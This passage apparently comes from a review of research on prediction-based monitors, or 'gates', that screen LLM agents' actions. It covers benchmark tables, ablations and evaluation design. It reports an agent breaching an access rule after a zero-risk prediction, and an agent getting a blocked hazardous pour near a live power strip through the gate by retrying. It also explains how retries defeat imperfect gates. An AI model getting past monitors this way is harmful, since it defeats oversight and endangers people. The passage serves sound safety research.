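| Gemini-3.7-Flash | none | 69.51 | 88.07 | 20.38 |
| | advisory | 70.12 | 88.21 | 20.00 |
| | enforced | 72.20 | 88.16 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | none | 64.41 | 85.69 | 28.29 |
| | advisory | 62.54 | 84.22 | 28.86 |
| | enforced | 74.50 | 77.26 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | none | 72.51 | 89.81 | 27.50 |
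| | advisory | 75.12 | 83.31 | 22.00 |
| | enforced | 78.29 | 85.15 | 26.00 |

On digital tasks, enforcement made all four models safer, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably fewer tasks. Qwen also became safer when a different language model made its predictions. On household tasks, only Gemini gained from enforcement. Some of the household differences are probably noise, since GPT's safe successes were 5.5 points lower in the advisory setting than with no prediction, even though it never consulted the world model.

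Enforcement increased the average number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per digital task from 134,710 to 850,448, a factor of 6.3. For household tasks, it increased the number by a factor of 3.2.

Advice had little effect on safety. On digital tasks, the agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their action after about nine in ten of these predictions, but the recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections was at most 20%. Some agents treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to do what they had already prepared. One filed a compliance report after such a prediction, and the benchmark recorded an access-rule breach in that run.

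The researchers also tested the predictions separately. They cut recorded runs off partway and asked seven models whether a particular later action would break a rule. Models with high accuracy often had low *recall*, the share of risky actions that a model identifies. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags two of them and no safe ones, its accuracy is 92% but its recall is 20%. Recall often fell for actions beyond the first, although it stayed fairly stable for some models.

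Part of the difficulty is that the question requires a model to predict what the agent will do several actions later, and the recorded run is only one possible continuation. A shield can refuse a later action when the agent proposes it, so what matters now is recognising an action after which harm can no longer be prevented. This test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise such actions.

### Foresight or refusal

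An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so a monitor can raise the safety score just by blocking more actions. Zhao and colleagues examined this by changing the feedback in the enforced setting. In one version, they kept the verdict but replaced its explanation with unrelated text. In another, they inverted the prediction, so the gate blocked actions the world model predicted to be safe and allowed those it predicted to be risky. In a third, they ran each action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and used the real result instead of a prediction.

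A simple yardstick helps to interpret the scores. Imagine a monitor with no foresight that cancels a random share of the tasks before they start. If a cancelled task scores 100 for safety and 0 for completion, this monitor can reach any safety score S above Qwen's original 76.81, but completion then falls to 83.63 × (100 − S) / (100 − 76.81). For Qwen, the comparison is:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion | Completion with random cancelling |
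|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.10 | 82.41 | 53.7 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.56 | 71.92 | 41.3 |
| Inverted | 90.13 | 13.67 | 35.6 |
| Sandbox | 84.71 | 78.30 | 55.1 |

Inverted predictions gave the highest safety score but did worse than cancelling tasks at random. With Gemini, they gave a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. Normal enforcement did far better than random cancelling for all four models, including Qwen, so its refusals were selective.

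The gate still used the original verdict in the version with unrelated text, although Zhao and colleagues conclude from that version that safety gains can persist when the predictions are corrupted. The result shows that Qwen needed the explanation to finish more of its tasks, but not to be safe. For Gemini, unrelated text lowered both the safety and task-completion scores.

Violations also remained with the sandbox, although it used real results rather than predictions. A check that covered every action and every rule should have left almost none, so gaps in the checks probably explain some of them. Qwen did no better with the sandbox than with predictions, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. Gemini's gains suggest that more accurate information about the next step can help.

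An agent can also get past a gate by retrying. In one household run, the gate blocked the agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off first, but the strip had no switch that the agent could use. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model now rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed it, although the hazard hadn't changed. If a gate wrongly admits a dangerous action 20% of the time and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes the action three times has a 49% chance of getting it through.

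Selective refusal doesn't have to come from foresight, because the world model also rechecks the action against the rules, as a monitor that judged only the present action would. Zhao and colleagues didn't include such a monitor. The comparison between SafePred and HarmonyGuard does include one, but SafePred also revises the agent's plan, which may account for part of its advantage.

The best evidence that foresight helps a monitor comes from Xiong and colleagues. When they removed the prediction task from their monitor, the rate of unsafe outcomes on LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, rose from 7.5% to 21.1%. On AgentDojo, successful attacks rose from 5.4% to 9.2%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 68.0% to 52.6%. Prediction therefore improved both safety and task completion on AgentDojo, which more frequent refusals can't explain. When they replaced the predicted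 summary with what actually happened next, unsafe outcomes on LPS-Bench fell further, to 5.3%. But they report no completion rate for LPS-Bench, so the larger safety gain from prediction on that benchmark could come partly from refusals.

A fair test would compare monitors at the same completion or false-alarm rate. Detection rates alone are misleading. When Lin and colleagues removed parts of DreamGuard, two of the reduced versions detected every unsafe run in one collection but raised false alarms on 74% and 92% of the safe ones. The test should also give each setup the same number of tokens, since an agent without predictions could use the extra tokens to check its own work. To test whether the content of the predictions matters, researchers could give the gate predictions from other runs, keep its refusal rate the same, and check whether safety changes.

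The test also needs tasks with delayed harm, each labeled with the last action at which a refusal would still prevent the harm. A warning after that point counts as a missed danger. An earlier warning isn't necessarily better, because stopping an agent that could still have turned back may end a run that would have stayed safe. Lin and colleagues nevertheless count it as a merit that DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 actions before the first hazardous one on SafetyDrift.
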